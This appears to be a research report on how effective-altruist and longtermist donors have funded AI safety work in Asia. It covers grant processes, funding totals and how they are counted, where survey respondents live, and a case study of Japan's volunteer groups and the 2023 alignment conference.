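# Effective-altruist and longtermist funding for AI safety in Asia: where it went and whether concern depended on it

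## The funders, the groups and the question

A small number of Western donors supply most of the philanthropic money for work on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI). Most of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. Some of their money has gone to Asia, and some Asian scientists have publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. Whether the money contributed to the warnings depends partly on who the donors are, what they believe and how their grants reach recipients such as a discussion group in Tokyo.

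### How AI became a cause

Effective altruism took shape in the late 2000s among philosophers and donors who wanted to compare charities by how much good each dollar did. Its first causes were mainly global poverty and health. It now has its own local groups, conferences and funds.

Many effective altruists also accept longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future, above all from human extinction, is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that if humanity survives, far more people will live in the future than are alive today, so extinction would prevent all of those lives as well as end the present ones. Even a small cut in the chance of extinction could then outweigh large benefits to people now living. Critics reply that nobody can estimate such small probabilities well, or that people who may never exist have a weaker claim on help than people who do.

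The specific worry about AI owes much to the rationalist community, the network around the forum LessWrong, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members argued early on that a machine much more capable than people might pursue goals its makers never intended, and that nobody would then be able to stop it. The rationalists and the effective altruists share many members, and both drew on the academic work of Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford until the university closed it in April 2024. His writing about AI replacing humanity made him a celebrity, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Oxford University shuts down Elon Musk’s favored transhumanist institute* (2024), and Elon Musk paid for research at the institute on the threat from AI in 2015.

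To get from an argument about extinction to funding work on AI, donors also needed a method for choosing causes. Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest funder in the field, compares causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropy it already attracts) and tractability (how much more money would help). For a longtermist in the mid-2010s, AI rated very highly on importance, because the whole future was at stake, and on neglectedness, because hardly anyone worked on the problem. Its tractability was more of a guess. The organisation began making AI grants in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and now says that it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety. That claim is about researchers and organisations, and doesn't establish how many people would have worried about AI without the funding.

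### The funders

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises donations by Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Evaluators rank the applications, Tallinn decides how much weight each evaluator gets, and an algorithm uses the weighted rankings to recommend grants.

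The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. Its managers closed it in 2026. EA Funds, which housed it, then opened the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes as offering early-stage money to people and organisations starting something new. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* does not apply the assessment of the old fund to the new one, because both the staff and the scope have changed.

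Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, but also runs its own funds. Manifund, an online platform founded in 2023, publishes its grants and specialises in regranting, which means giving money to intermediaries who choose the final recipients.

These funders overlap in money and people. Open Philanthropy helped pay Longview's early running costs. Oliver Habryka managed grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, helped design the Survival and Flourishing Fund's system for fast grants, and in 2026 started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which Tallinn, Moskovitz and others fund projects from a shared pool of applications. Coefficient Giving concedes in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it and Good Ventures account for a large share of the field's philanthropy, and that other donors could correct its blind spots. An applicant in Asia who is rejected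 by one funder may well depend on the same donors or grantmakers at the next.

### From application to payment

Volunteers who run a weekly AI safety discussion group in an Asian city might want to pay an organiser. Coefficient Giving supports such groups as part of its field-building, which also includes courses, fellowships and events that bring people into a research field. Its call for applications, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, gives AI Safety Tokyo as an example. Coefficient Giving accepts applications at any time and promises most decisions within three months.

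Most recipients, however, do not apply through an open call. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, staff typically identify grantees themselves and start the conversation. The funder now relies on this approach even more in AI policy. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance was open to applicants from any country until January 2026, when it closed the request so that staff could spend more time looking for gaps on their own. A foreign group that no one on the staff has heard of can therefore miss out on funding without appearing among the rejections. The volunteers' best chance of being noticed is probably to write in English or attend the conferences that grantmakers go to.

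When someone notices a group, a staff member called the investigator writes a short case for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator usually spends one to three months asking what the group would do, what might go wrong and how it would use grants of different sizes. Applicants put in about 20 hours. Applications from an open call can skip part of this process. Senior staff then approve or refuse the grant, often within two weeks.

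After approving a grant, Coefficient Giving generally recommends it to a partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which makes its own legal checks and pays the money. More than 99.5% of the grants that reach this stage have gone through, so the law seldom stops a grant this late. The figure excludes people who gave up earlier because they saw no way to meet the conditions.

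According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, Coefficient Giving can fund a body without charitable status, but the body must be a legal entity with a bank account in its own name. An informal group like our volunteers has neither legal status nor such an account. It can apply through one of its members as an individual, or find a receiving charity, a legal body that accepts the grant on its behalf. (American funders usually say "fiscal sponsor".) This arrangement is routine. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, for instance, lists the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation as the receiving charity for a grant to Convergent Research. It becomes a problem where no local charity is willing or allowed to accept the grant.

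Registered foreign non-profits face a different hurdle, because US private foundations can incur a tax penalty on grants to foreign organisations unless they follow one of two procedures recognised by the IRS, the American tax authority. In an equivalency determination, the funder establishes that the foreign body is equivalent to a US public charity. Under expenditure responsibility, the funder skips that finding but must see that the recipient spends the grant on its charitable purpose, with reports to prove it. Council on Foundations' *Equivalency Determination or Expenditure Responsibility* lists the need for English translations, affidavits and detailed accounts from previous years among the drawbacks of equivalency determination. Coefficient Giving offers help with translation, and it also checks the names of key staff against US sanctions lists. Either procedure commonly takes 45 to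 90 days, though a few organisations already have a certificate on file. In 2024 the median foreign non-profit waited 40 days from approval to payment, compared with 22 for an American one. This is more a nuisance than a barrier, at least for groups that complete the process. The recipient's own government may also delay or refuse the grant if it regulates money from abroad.

Tallinn's money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has firmer exclusions. An application goes first to about 40 people called Speculators, each of whom has a budget for fast grants. *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* lists the Speculators who have made their names public, including Yudkowsky and several other well-known rationalists. An application usually needs a grant from a Speculator to be considered in the main round; in past rounds, more than 95% of those that evaluators considered had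 one. Under the 2026 rules, a non-profit must have charity status or a host that has it, and individuals must have a host. SFF normally funds companies only in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. It cannot recommend money for charities in countries that the United States has declared foreign adversaries. SFF does not list those countries, but the US Commerce Department's list includes China and Hong Kong.

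For years the Long-Term Future Fund was the obvious funder for people who fitted neither route. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a departing manager writes that unusual grants, including those to individuals, took a disproportionate share of time and created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and that this came to limit which grants the manager would consider. The new AI fund still accepts individuals, and Lightcone Commons accepts individuals and non-American organisations.

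Some groups may choose to go without this funding. Coefficient Giving itself argues that policy advocates do better with donors who fit their local and political setting, such as European funders for European policy. By the same reasoning, an Asian think tank that hopes to advise its government might decide that the salaries a Californian foundation could fund are not worth the loss of trust.

After a grant is made, the investigator typically checks on progress about every six months. Renewal requires another investigation and, at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a new application to a partly new set of evaluators. Funders also withdraw, as Open Philanthropy did in October 2023 when it gave the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, an "exit grant" meant to cover about a year of operations. A decision like that could force a young organisation with a single foreign donor to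 close.

### Concern, framing and the Statement of 2023

Funding might change what people believe about AI, or only how they talk about it. Concern means a person's or institution's belief that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Extinction-risk framing means presenting AI safety mainly as a way to prevent such an event. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone.

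Coefficient Giving's own call for field-building projects never uses the word "extinction". It describes changes as large as the Industrial Revolution, which might go well or badly, and invites economists and security engineers to help. Yet in its call on AI governance, the same funder warned that AI could soon cause catastrophic harm, through deliberate misuse or because people lose control of it. An Asian university or ministry could likewise hold this belief just as firmly and publish only on "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI.

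The best-known example of the framing is the Statement on AI Risk of 30 May 2023. It is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at Cambridge, initiated it, and the Center for AI Safety organised and hosted it. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories from the AI field. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlighted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signatories listed in Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also include Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Audrey Tang,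 then Taiwan's digital minister.

The sentence commits its signatories to very little, since it contains no account of how AI might kill everyone, no date and no policy. The organisers said they wanted to make it easier for people to voice a worry they found difficult to express, and to let those who shared it see how many others did. ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* likewise describes the Center as having persuaded industry leaders to "come out publicly with their concerns". On that account, many signatories were already concerned before they took up the framing.

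The German broadcaster DW put the warning in quotation marks in its headline *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), so its editors could report the claim without believing it. Grant applicants may have a reason to do something similar. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving told them that familiarity with its outlook would probably improve their chances, though it also expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. A researcher could learn to write about catastrophe for the funder without changing their own views.

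The Center for AI Safety also received a grant from Open Philanthropy, *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, in November 2022, six months before the Statement. Effective-altruist money therefore helped to sustain the organisation that produced the framing's most famous sentence. Whether that money led any signatory to hold the belief is a separate question.

### What the two hypotheses assert

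Funding created concern in a country if people there came to believe in the danger of AI because they took a course, joined a group or accepted a job that a grant had paid for. In that case, few of them held the belief beforehand, and few would hold it now without the grants. Funding followed concern if people reached the belief by other routes, such as their own research, a book or the arrival of ChatGPT, and funders found them afterwards. Their belief would then remain if the grants ended, though perhaps with fewer organisations and salaries to support it.

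In a weak sense, funding follows concern nearly everywhere, because the first grantee in a country is usually someone who already worries about AI. The more important question is whether funding also followed concern among everyone else: the students who join that person's group, the professors who sign letters, the officials who set up an AI safety institute (a government-backed body that tests AI systems or sets guidance on their risks), and the wider public. The answer may differ among these groups within one country. Funding may also have had effects that neither hypothesis describes, such as bringing scattered people who were already worried into organizations with paid staff, or leading them to talk about extinction.

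Dates help to separate these possibilities, but they can mislead in both directions. Grants usually leave a dated public record, while a scientist may hold a belief for years before stating it, so the money can seem to have come before the concern when it did not. Counting only the grants that crossed a border leads to the opposite error of overlooking the funding's influence. A student in Beijing or Bangalore who read Bostrom in 2016 was learning from an institute that Western donors had helped to fund, even though no funder had paid for anything in either city on the student's behalf.

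## Where AI safety grants went and where effective altruists live

Very little of the philanthropic money for AI safety has gone to organisations in Asia, and few of the people who call themselves effective altruists live there. The exact shares depend on how they are counted. A grant for work in Singapore may be listed under a European charity, and a voluntary survey may miss most of a country's effective altruists because nobody there passed it on.

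### The totals for 2025 and 2026

The most recent totals come from the 1 November version of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Many are best guesses from public information. The totals include some donors outside effective altruism, such as the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | The 2026 figure covers all catastrophic risks |
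| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate; no list of AI safety grants yet |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Mostly recommendations to other donors |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Swiss non-profit that also supports other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100M | British non-profit with a focus on Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
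| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | First round only |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Several donors; fills urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Training organisation that now makes small grants |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | unknown | $10M | Backed by a German technology investor |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Online platform |
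| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | The 2025 figure is for the Long-Term Future Fund |

The 2025 figures add up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient Giving supplied 72%. The 2026 figures add up to about $1.85 billion, 54% of it from Coefficient Giving. The 2026 total is much less reliable because it mixes grants already made with plans and targets. Longview, for instance, has taken down the page where it said it aimed to move $200 million.

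The table also has fewer independent donors than rows. Moskovitz, whose foundation provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, is paying $29.0 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026, and Tallinn is paying $34.1 million. Both men also contribute to Lightcone Commons.

For people in Asia with a small project, the last row may matter more than the first. The Long-Term Future Fund made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024, typically of $10,000 to $150,000. Its public database lists only 20 grants for 2025. BlueDot has since taken over some of this grantmaking. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million. The average was about $7,200, roughly what a student group might need for a year of events.

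### Why one funder has four totals

There are at least four figures for what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025. The lowest, more than $150 million, comes from MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for a fellowship with the funder. That figure covers only one team, which funds technical research, so it excludes AI policy.

A wider figure is $324.3 million, the sum of the 189 grants that the funder lists under its main AI fund. According to Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*, this fund supports governance work and capacity building as well as technical research. Manifund reaches $409 million by adding 43 grants, worth $85.0 million, from a second fund for global catastrophic risks. Whether that second fund belongs in a total for AI safety is a matter of judgement.

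Coefficient Giving said in September 2026 that it had committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. That is more than its database shows for the whole main fund, even though the figure excludes AI governance, so the database must be missing some grants. Manifund identified several large ones: $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to the research group Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. These total at least $240 million, compared with the $287 million that the two funds together had listed for 2026 by the beginning of November.

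The lists' figures for past years also change. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the second fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because staff redated or recategorized some grants.

Regranting causes the opposite problem, because the same dollar can be counted twice. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists a $25.6 million grant to BlueDot in June 2025, all of which counts towards that year even though it was meant to last three. When BlueDot passes some of that money on to a student, it is counted again under BlueDot. Outsiders can't tell how much is double counted, because BlueDot has raised $71 million in total and its payments can't be traced to particular donors. The overlap is visible at Manifund, where the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through the platform, more than a quarter of Manifund's own total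 for that year.

### Asian recipients in the public lists

A third-party list of Coefficient Giving's 50 largest AI grants has one recipient in Jerusalem and none in East, South or Southeast Asia. That isn't very surprising, because new organisations rarely start with several million dollars. If Asian groups received many small grants, those grants would not appear on this list.

Some parts of Open Philanthropy's own database include much smaller grants. One listing from around early 2025 has 25 AI grants, one of them for only $18,548. None went to a named Asian recipient. About two-thirds of the money went to the United States and 30% to two British recipients, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. An Australian policy group, a series of AI safety bootcamps and a fellowship in European technology policy shared most of the remainder.

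Of the 20 latest grants in the Good Ventures database, all from May and June 2025, 13 were for AI or catastrophic risks, and again none of the recipients was Asian. Excluding one duplicate, the two listings cover 37 grants, while the main AI fund has made more than 570. The rest could easily include a few small Asian grants, as the funder's mention of AI Safety Tokyo suggests. But if Asia had received even a tenth of the grants, a sample of 37 would probably have included three or four.

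Open Philanthropy funded field-building outside the rich English-speaking countries, including $652,465 for a summer programme for Brazilian students and $390,155 for a fellowship on the future of AI at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. Both grants went to people who already had a specific programme to run. Asia may therefore have received few grants partly because the staff knew few Asian organisers, though the public lists don't show how many Asian applicants they rejected.

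The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants table is more useful here, because it goes back to 2019 and names both the organisation and the receiving charity for each grant. Up to 2023, its only entry for a project in East, South or Southeast Asia is $115,000 in 2021 for Emergent Ventures India, which gives small grants to promising people. The receiving charity was the Mercatus Center, an American research centre, and the stated purpose does not mention AI.

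This changed in 2025, when the fund recommended $300,000 for the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a shared base for people in the field. It also made a matching pledge of $36,000, which Tallinn pays only if the Hub raises money elsewhere. In 2026 the Hub received $474,000 and a matching pledge of $496,000. A second organisation, Neo Research, received $553,000 and a pledge of $114,000, with the Hub's company as its receiving charity.

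Including pledges, these two grants come to $1.64 million, or 2.6% of the 2026 main round. The Hub's share of the 2025 round was about 1%. Judging by where the receiving charities are based, only the United States, Britain and the Netherlands got more than Singapore in 2026. Tallinn alone funded both Singaporean grants. Moskovitz, who co-funded many of the other grants, contributed to neither, but he did provide more than $1.2 million for the Oxford China Policy Lab, which works on China from England.

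### Three ways to count the same grants

As the last example suggests, a grant could be counted as Asian based on the legal body that receives the money, where people do the work, or the purpose of the work. The choice makes a large difference for three organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported between 2024 and 2026.

The three organisations are the Singapore AI Safety Hub, FAR.AI and the Safe AI Forum. FAR.AI is an American research non-profit with an office in Singapore. The Safe AI Forum organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The table below uses the amounts from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including matching pledges.

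| Organisation | All grants, 2024–2026 | Asian by legal recipient | Asian by place of work | Asian by purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore AI Safety Hub | $1.31M | $0.97M | $1.31M | $1.31M |
| Safe AI Forum | $1.08M | $0 | unclear | $1.08M |
| FAR.AI | $2.18M | $0 | unclear | $0 |
| Total | $4.56M | $0.97M (21%) | at least $1.31M (29%) | $2.39M (52%) |

The Hub's two grants show that the legal count can be arbitrary. The 2025 grant went to Impact Academy Limited, which has a Scandinavian sister foundation, and the 2026 grant went to the Hub's own company. The Hub was in Singapore both times, but sorting the grants by receiving charity would place it there only in 2026.

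FAR.AI is the hardest to place. Its grants are for general support, so it can spend them on whatever it considers most useful, and the table does not break them down by office. If a fifth of its work took place in Singapore, the Asian share by place of work would rise from 29% to 38%. The Safe AI Forum is also hard to place, since it has held meetings in both China and Europe. By purpose, however, it clearly belongs to Asia, because its dialogue could not exist without the Chinese scientists.

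The fund gave about $140 million in total in those three years. Asia's share was 1.2% by legal recipient, all of it in Singapore, and at least 1.4% by place of work. The share is 4% in a count by purpose that also includes the Oxford China Policy Lab.

Place of work is probably the most useful of these measures for judging whether money created concern about AI. A paid organiser in Singapore can talk to students there every week, while a policy researcher in Oxford may know a great deal about China without changing the mind of anyone who lives there. The count by purpose is better for judging how much Western donors cared about Asia.

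### Grants that the lists would not show

All of these shares are based on public grants, but money can reach Asia in several ways without appearing in a list, most simply through a contract. Open Philanthropy typically did not publish pages for its agreements with contractors. It made an exception for Data for India, which received $600,000 over two years to analyse and publicise health and development data. A similar contract with an AI policy adviser in Delhi or Seoul would normally have left no public record.

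Other donors may also fund projects that Coefficient Giving has investigated. In its call for AI governance projects, Coefficient Giving told applicants that more than 20 other philanthropists were interested in its recommendations. A grant from one of them might not appear in Coefficient Giving's database or any other.

Regranting also hides the final recipient. Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI $12 million for a programme that supports academics and independent researchers. Open Philanthropy's database can show only a grant to an American non-profit, wherever the researchers live. *FAR.AI Grant Program* lists the final recipients, and the first two work at the Berkeley and Santa Barbara campuses of the University of California. The programme considers only researchers whom established experts have nominated, which probably favours people in those experts' academic circles.

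The biggest unknown is the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors and publishes no totals. Its priorities include AI safety capacity and international cooperation in Asia, explicitly including China, and the Singapore AI Safety Hub is one of its grantees. According to a job advertisement that Manifund found, it had mobilised more than $60 million in 2026 by August. Some of that money may not have been spent, and the foundation also works in Europe. But if a tenth of it went to Asia, that $6 million would exceed the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total giving for Asian purposes over three years, even on the widest count.

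Unpublished grants on this scale could matter a lot in Singapore, where a few salaried people make up much of the field, but they would matter less globally. Another $10 million for Asia in 2025 would still have been less than 2% of the year's global total.

### The same funder's other work in Asia

Coefficient Giving's other programmes suggest that spending money in Asia is not too difficult for an American foundation. Under its old name, it granted Evidence Action $33.4 million for water chlorination in India, about six times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's three-year total for Asian purposes.

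| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Action | Water chlorination in India | $33.4M |
| Osaka University | Reproductive biology | $2.5M |
| Center for Study of Science, Technology and Policy | Centre for air pollution studies in India | $2.0M |
| Albright Stonebridge Group | Advocacy on South Korean foreign aid | $1.0M |
| Environment & Animal Society of Taiwan | Welfare of farm animals | $650,000 |
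| IDinsight | Public health surveys in India | $282,000 |
| Against Malaria Foundation Korea | Operating costs | $240,000 |
| AirEmissions Consultants | Air quality in Pakistan | $100,000 |

If grants are counted by legal recipient, those to Evidence Action, an American organisation, and Albright Stonebridge, a consulting firm in Washington, are not Asian. But the Japanese university, the Indian think tank and the Taiwanese and Korean charities are local bodies, and together they received about $5.4 million. The funder's staff can evidently find such organisations, check them and get money to them. None of the recipients in the table is in mainland China, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the same would be possible there.

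The causes differ because a donor who wants to provide clean water to Indian villages has to pay for work in India, while AI safety research can happen almost anywhere. Many of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are in California, so a grantmaker who wants to influence them, or the government that regulates them, has good reason to start in America.

Funders' familiarity with a country also affects where grants go. Good Ventures made an early grant of $100,000 to the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, for its work in India and China. According to the grant page, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Brookings Institution*, the funder's policy work had otherwise concentrated on the United States because its staff found American policy easier to understand and saw good opportunities there. The same reasoning would count against even a good proposal to advise a ministry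 in Tokyo.

Where a funder's grants go can change when it hires people for a region. Open Philanthropy's grants for clean air in India and Pakistan came from a separate focus area for South Asian air quality, but it had no regional focus area for AI. If a staff member had been responsible for AI safety in Asia, the list of recipients might look different, although the funder could reasonably have thought that its next dollar would do more good in Washington.

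### Where effective altruists live

Grantmakers tend to meet applicants through the effective altruism movement, so where its members live might explain where the grants went. The best evidence on where members live is the EA Survey, an online questionnaire open to anyone who identifies with effective altruism. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that itself received $2.1 million in general support from Open Philanthropy for 2024, analyses the answers.

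Respondents choose to take part in the survey, so they are not a random sample, and many hear about it through a local group or a newsletter. This can distort the results for small countries in both directions. Nearly all the members may respond if an energetic organiser reminds them, but the survey may reach hardly anyone in a place without an organiser. Some countries have ranked among the top ten for effective altruists per head in one year and had no respondents in the next.

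The survey may also miss people who know these ideas only through Japanese or Chinese texts, because most writing about effective altruism is in English. Its numbers are therefore more useful for broad regions than for individual Asian countries.

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* collected responses from people in 60 countries in September and October of that year. Of the respondents, 55% lived in the United States or Britain, 24% elsewhere in Europe, 10% in Australia or New Zealand, and 4% in Canada, leaving about 7% for Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East combined. India and China, which have more than a third of the world's population, together had 1.4%, the same share as Sweden. That is fewer than 30 of the roughly 2,000 respondents.

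By the 2022 survey, the American and British share had fallen to 49%. Continental Europe gained almost all of the difference, rising to 32%, and the rest of the world stayed at about a fifth.

Little changed in the next two years. In Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in Britain, 32% elsewhere in Europe and 20% in the rest of the world. Canada and Australia made up almost nine points of that 20%. The remaining 11% or so covered Asia, New Zealand, Africa and Latin America, so Asia's own share must have been lower.

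In a reply to a reader, Moss added that about 7% of the sample came from low- and middle-income countries, and that Brazil, India, China and the Philippines made up roughly half of that 7%. These figures do not give an exact share for Asia, because the low- and middle-income group excludes high-income Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

Elsey and Moss report few or no respondents in Southeast Asia, Africa and the Middle East, as in earlier surveys. The Philippines is a partial exception. In Singapore, the Hub's grants therefore went to a region where the movement had few visible members. Singapore may still have had a small but active circle of people who never filled in the survey.

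Effective altruists in Asia also do not necessarily worry about AI. In 2019, survey respondents outside the United States and Europe gave higher priority to global poverty and climate change than American and European respondents did, and were less likely to choose the long-term future as their main cause. One suggested partial explanation was that many of them were new to the movement. By 2024 the ranking of causes was fairly similar across regions.

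### How well the two maps match

Asia as a whole had few effective altruists and received few AI safety grants, but the two did not always match within individual countries. Singapore had too few respondents to stand out in the survey, but received more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026 than Germany, which had 7% of all respondents in 2024. Every survey included members from India and China, but no organisation from either country appears in the samples of AI grants above. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules prevent it from recommending money for local charities in China.

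The largest gap is in Europe. Continental Europe was home to almost a third of the respondents in 2024 but received only about 2% of the money in Open Philanthropy's listing of 25 AI grants. It received about 7% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, counted by the location of the receiving charity. If money followed members, Berlin and Amsterdam would have had a much stronger claim to it than Singapore. With only 25 grants in Open Philanthropy's listing, a single large grant to a French or German group would have changed the result. But the gap is so wide that the number of members can hardly have been the main consideration.

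Existing organisations seem to have mattered more. In 2019, 24% of British respondents had worked for an effective-altruist organisation, compared with 7% of those outside Europe and the United States. A funder looking for someone to manage a large grant would have found more candidates in London or Oxford than in all of Asia. This was partly because the same funders had already helped many of those organisations grow. It is therefore hard to tell whether Asia received little money because it had few organisations, or the other way round.

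Migration further complicates counts of both grants and members by country. In the 2022 survey, 1.8% of respondents came from India, but fewer than half of them still lived there, and most of those who had left were in the United States. If someone who grew up in Chennai joins a fellowship in Berkeley, they count as an American member and the fellowship counts as an American grant.

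## Japan: volunteer groups and a well-funded state institute

In 2026 roughly a hundred people in Japan worked on AI safety outside the government, and almost none earned a salary for this work. The government's AI safety institute had just received about $56 million. Small foreign grants helped start some of the volunteer groups in 2023, but several of the Japanese researchers who lead them had already been thinking about the long-term future of AI for years.

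### Discussion before the grants

Koichi Takahashi, who researches AI and biology at the national laboratory RIKEN, has taken part in the Japanese debate. *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024) dates the debate to 2015, when academics began to hold "AI & Society" meetings. Takahashi advised the communications ministry on draft guidelines for AI research in 2017 and wrote a paper on scenarios for future machine intelligence in 2018. He also belongs to the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese non-profit that promotes general-purpose AI modelled on the brain.

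This doesn't prove that he or his colleagues feared extinction at the time, since a researcher can write about superintelligence without expecting a catastrophe. Takahashi says that long-term risks received relatively little attention in Japan, where people mostly discussed immediate problems such as bias, privacy and copyright. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, an account of Japanese AI policy from the American think tank CSIS, also separates "real social risks" from the risks of artificial general intelligence, or AI that could do most of what people can do. Still, some Japanese academics were discussing very capable future AI well before 2023, and the public grant lists, which are incomplete, show no effective-altruist money behind that work.

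Few people in the West seem to have noticed the early discussions of AI safety in Japan. Japan Alignment Conference's *Event details*, written for a meeting in 2023, explains that safety research in Japan and the West had developed mostly independently. In January of that year Blaine Rogers, a machine-learning engineer living in Tokyo, started a discussion group called AI Safety Tokyo. After what he calls some light research, he believed he was the only person in the country inclined to work on AI safety. But people in Japan had been meeting to discuss it since 2018, according to Esa Koskinen, who now helps to run Rogers's group. Rogers speaks Japanese, so language alone can't explain why he missed them. He may have been looking for people who used the vocabulary of LessWrong.

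### The groups that formed in 2023

Rogers paid for AI Safety Tokyo himself because visa problems kept him from seeking grants. In its first year, the group held 47 weekly study groups, which 52 people attended, 31 of them more than once. A typical meeting had seven people, including academics and employees of companies such as Google and Rakuten. Yudkowsky came once as a guest lecturer. Rogers later tried to sell an "impact certificate" on Manifund, which would have paid him retroactively for the year's work, but nobody bid.

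Foreign money arrived in February 2023, a month after the group's first meetings, when the Long-Term Future Fund approved $72,827 for a two-day workshop in Tokyo. This is the best-documented early grant for AI safety in Japan, but its legal recipient was Conjecture, an AI company in London, rather than the group. Conjecture organised the workshop with Araya, an AI company in Tokyo. *April 2023*, the fund's report on 16 months of grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), puts the total paid out at $12.16 million, of which the workshop accounted for about 0.6%.

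Caleb Parikh, who evaluated the application, knew of very little AI safety outreach to strong academic communities in Asia and wanted more of it. But he found it hard to judge the Japanese guests because he did not know the Japanese AI scene. He also had misgivings about Conjecture and wondered whether it would have held the event without the grant. These two doubts led him to rate the grant about a quarter as cost-effective as he otherwise would have. A Japanese organisation might not have raised the same misgivings as Conjecture, but Parikh would presumably have found it even harder to assess.

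The Japan Alignment Conference took place on 11 and 12 March 2023. The programme Conjecture announced in advance included a conversation between Jaan Tallinn and Ryota Kanai, the head of Araya. Of the 65 participants, 27 were from Japan, 21 were from Western countries and 17 attended online. Conjecture chose the Western guests, and Araya chose the Japanese ones, some of whom came from the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative and RIKEN.

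The survey taken after the conference is the closest thing in Japan to direct evidence that a grant created concern. Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* reports that nearly all the Japanese respondents said they had learned something about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Asked how the event had affected their thinking, most expressed urgency and concern. However, the organisers don't seem to have asked the same questions beforehand, and people who spend a weekend at such a conference are probably already more worried than their colleagues.

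Some participants also resisted the argument. One senior RIKEN researcher thought people obviously could not control a superintelligence, but might live alongside it. Conjecture linked this optimism to Buddhist and Shinto ideas, which it thought led many Japanese researchers to assume that a superintelligence would be conscious and friendly, but it based this broad claim on only one weekend. The word "alignment" also translates badly into Japanese, which made the idea of a misaligned AI harder to grasp.

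In 2023 EA Japan, the national effective altruism group, had about seven active core members. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports the movement's groups, paid two part-time organisers, Anneke Pogarell and Masayuki "Moon" Nagai, and Open Philanthropy paid a team of translators. The group ran a student conference for about 30 people and the first introductory course on effective altruism in Japanese, and put a complete Japanese version of the movement's handbook on its website.

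The two part-time organisers also helped the AI safety groups. After the March conference, they and other participants set up an online workspace for discussing alignment, which soon had nearly 150 members, and Nagai taught an online alignment course in Japanese. EA Japan has had trouble finding younger members. *Help fund Philosium Tokyo*, an appeal for a student conference in September 2026, describes the group as mostly seasoned professionals who lack "young minds". The conference's organisers were still looking for money.

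The most lasting result of the conference was probably the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit. Takahashi chairs it, Kanai co-founded it, and Hiroshi Yamakawa, who chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, is a director. All three already knew about advanced AI before the $72,827 workshop, so it may have helped them meet potential allies and start an organisation rather than made them concerned.

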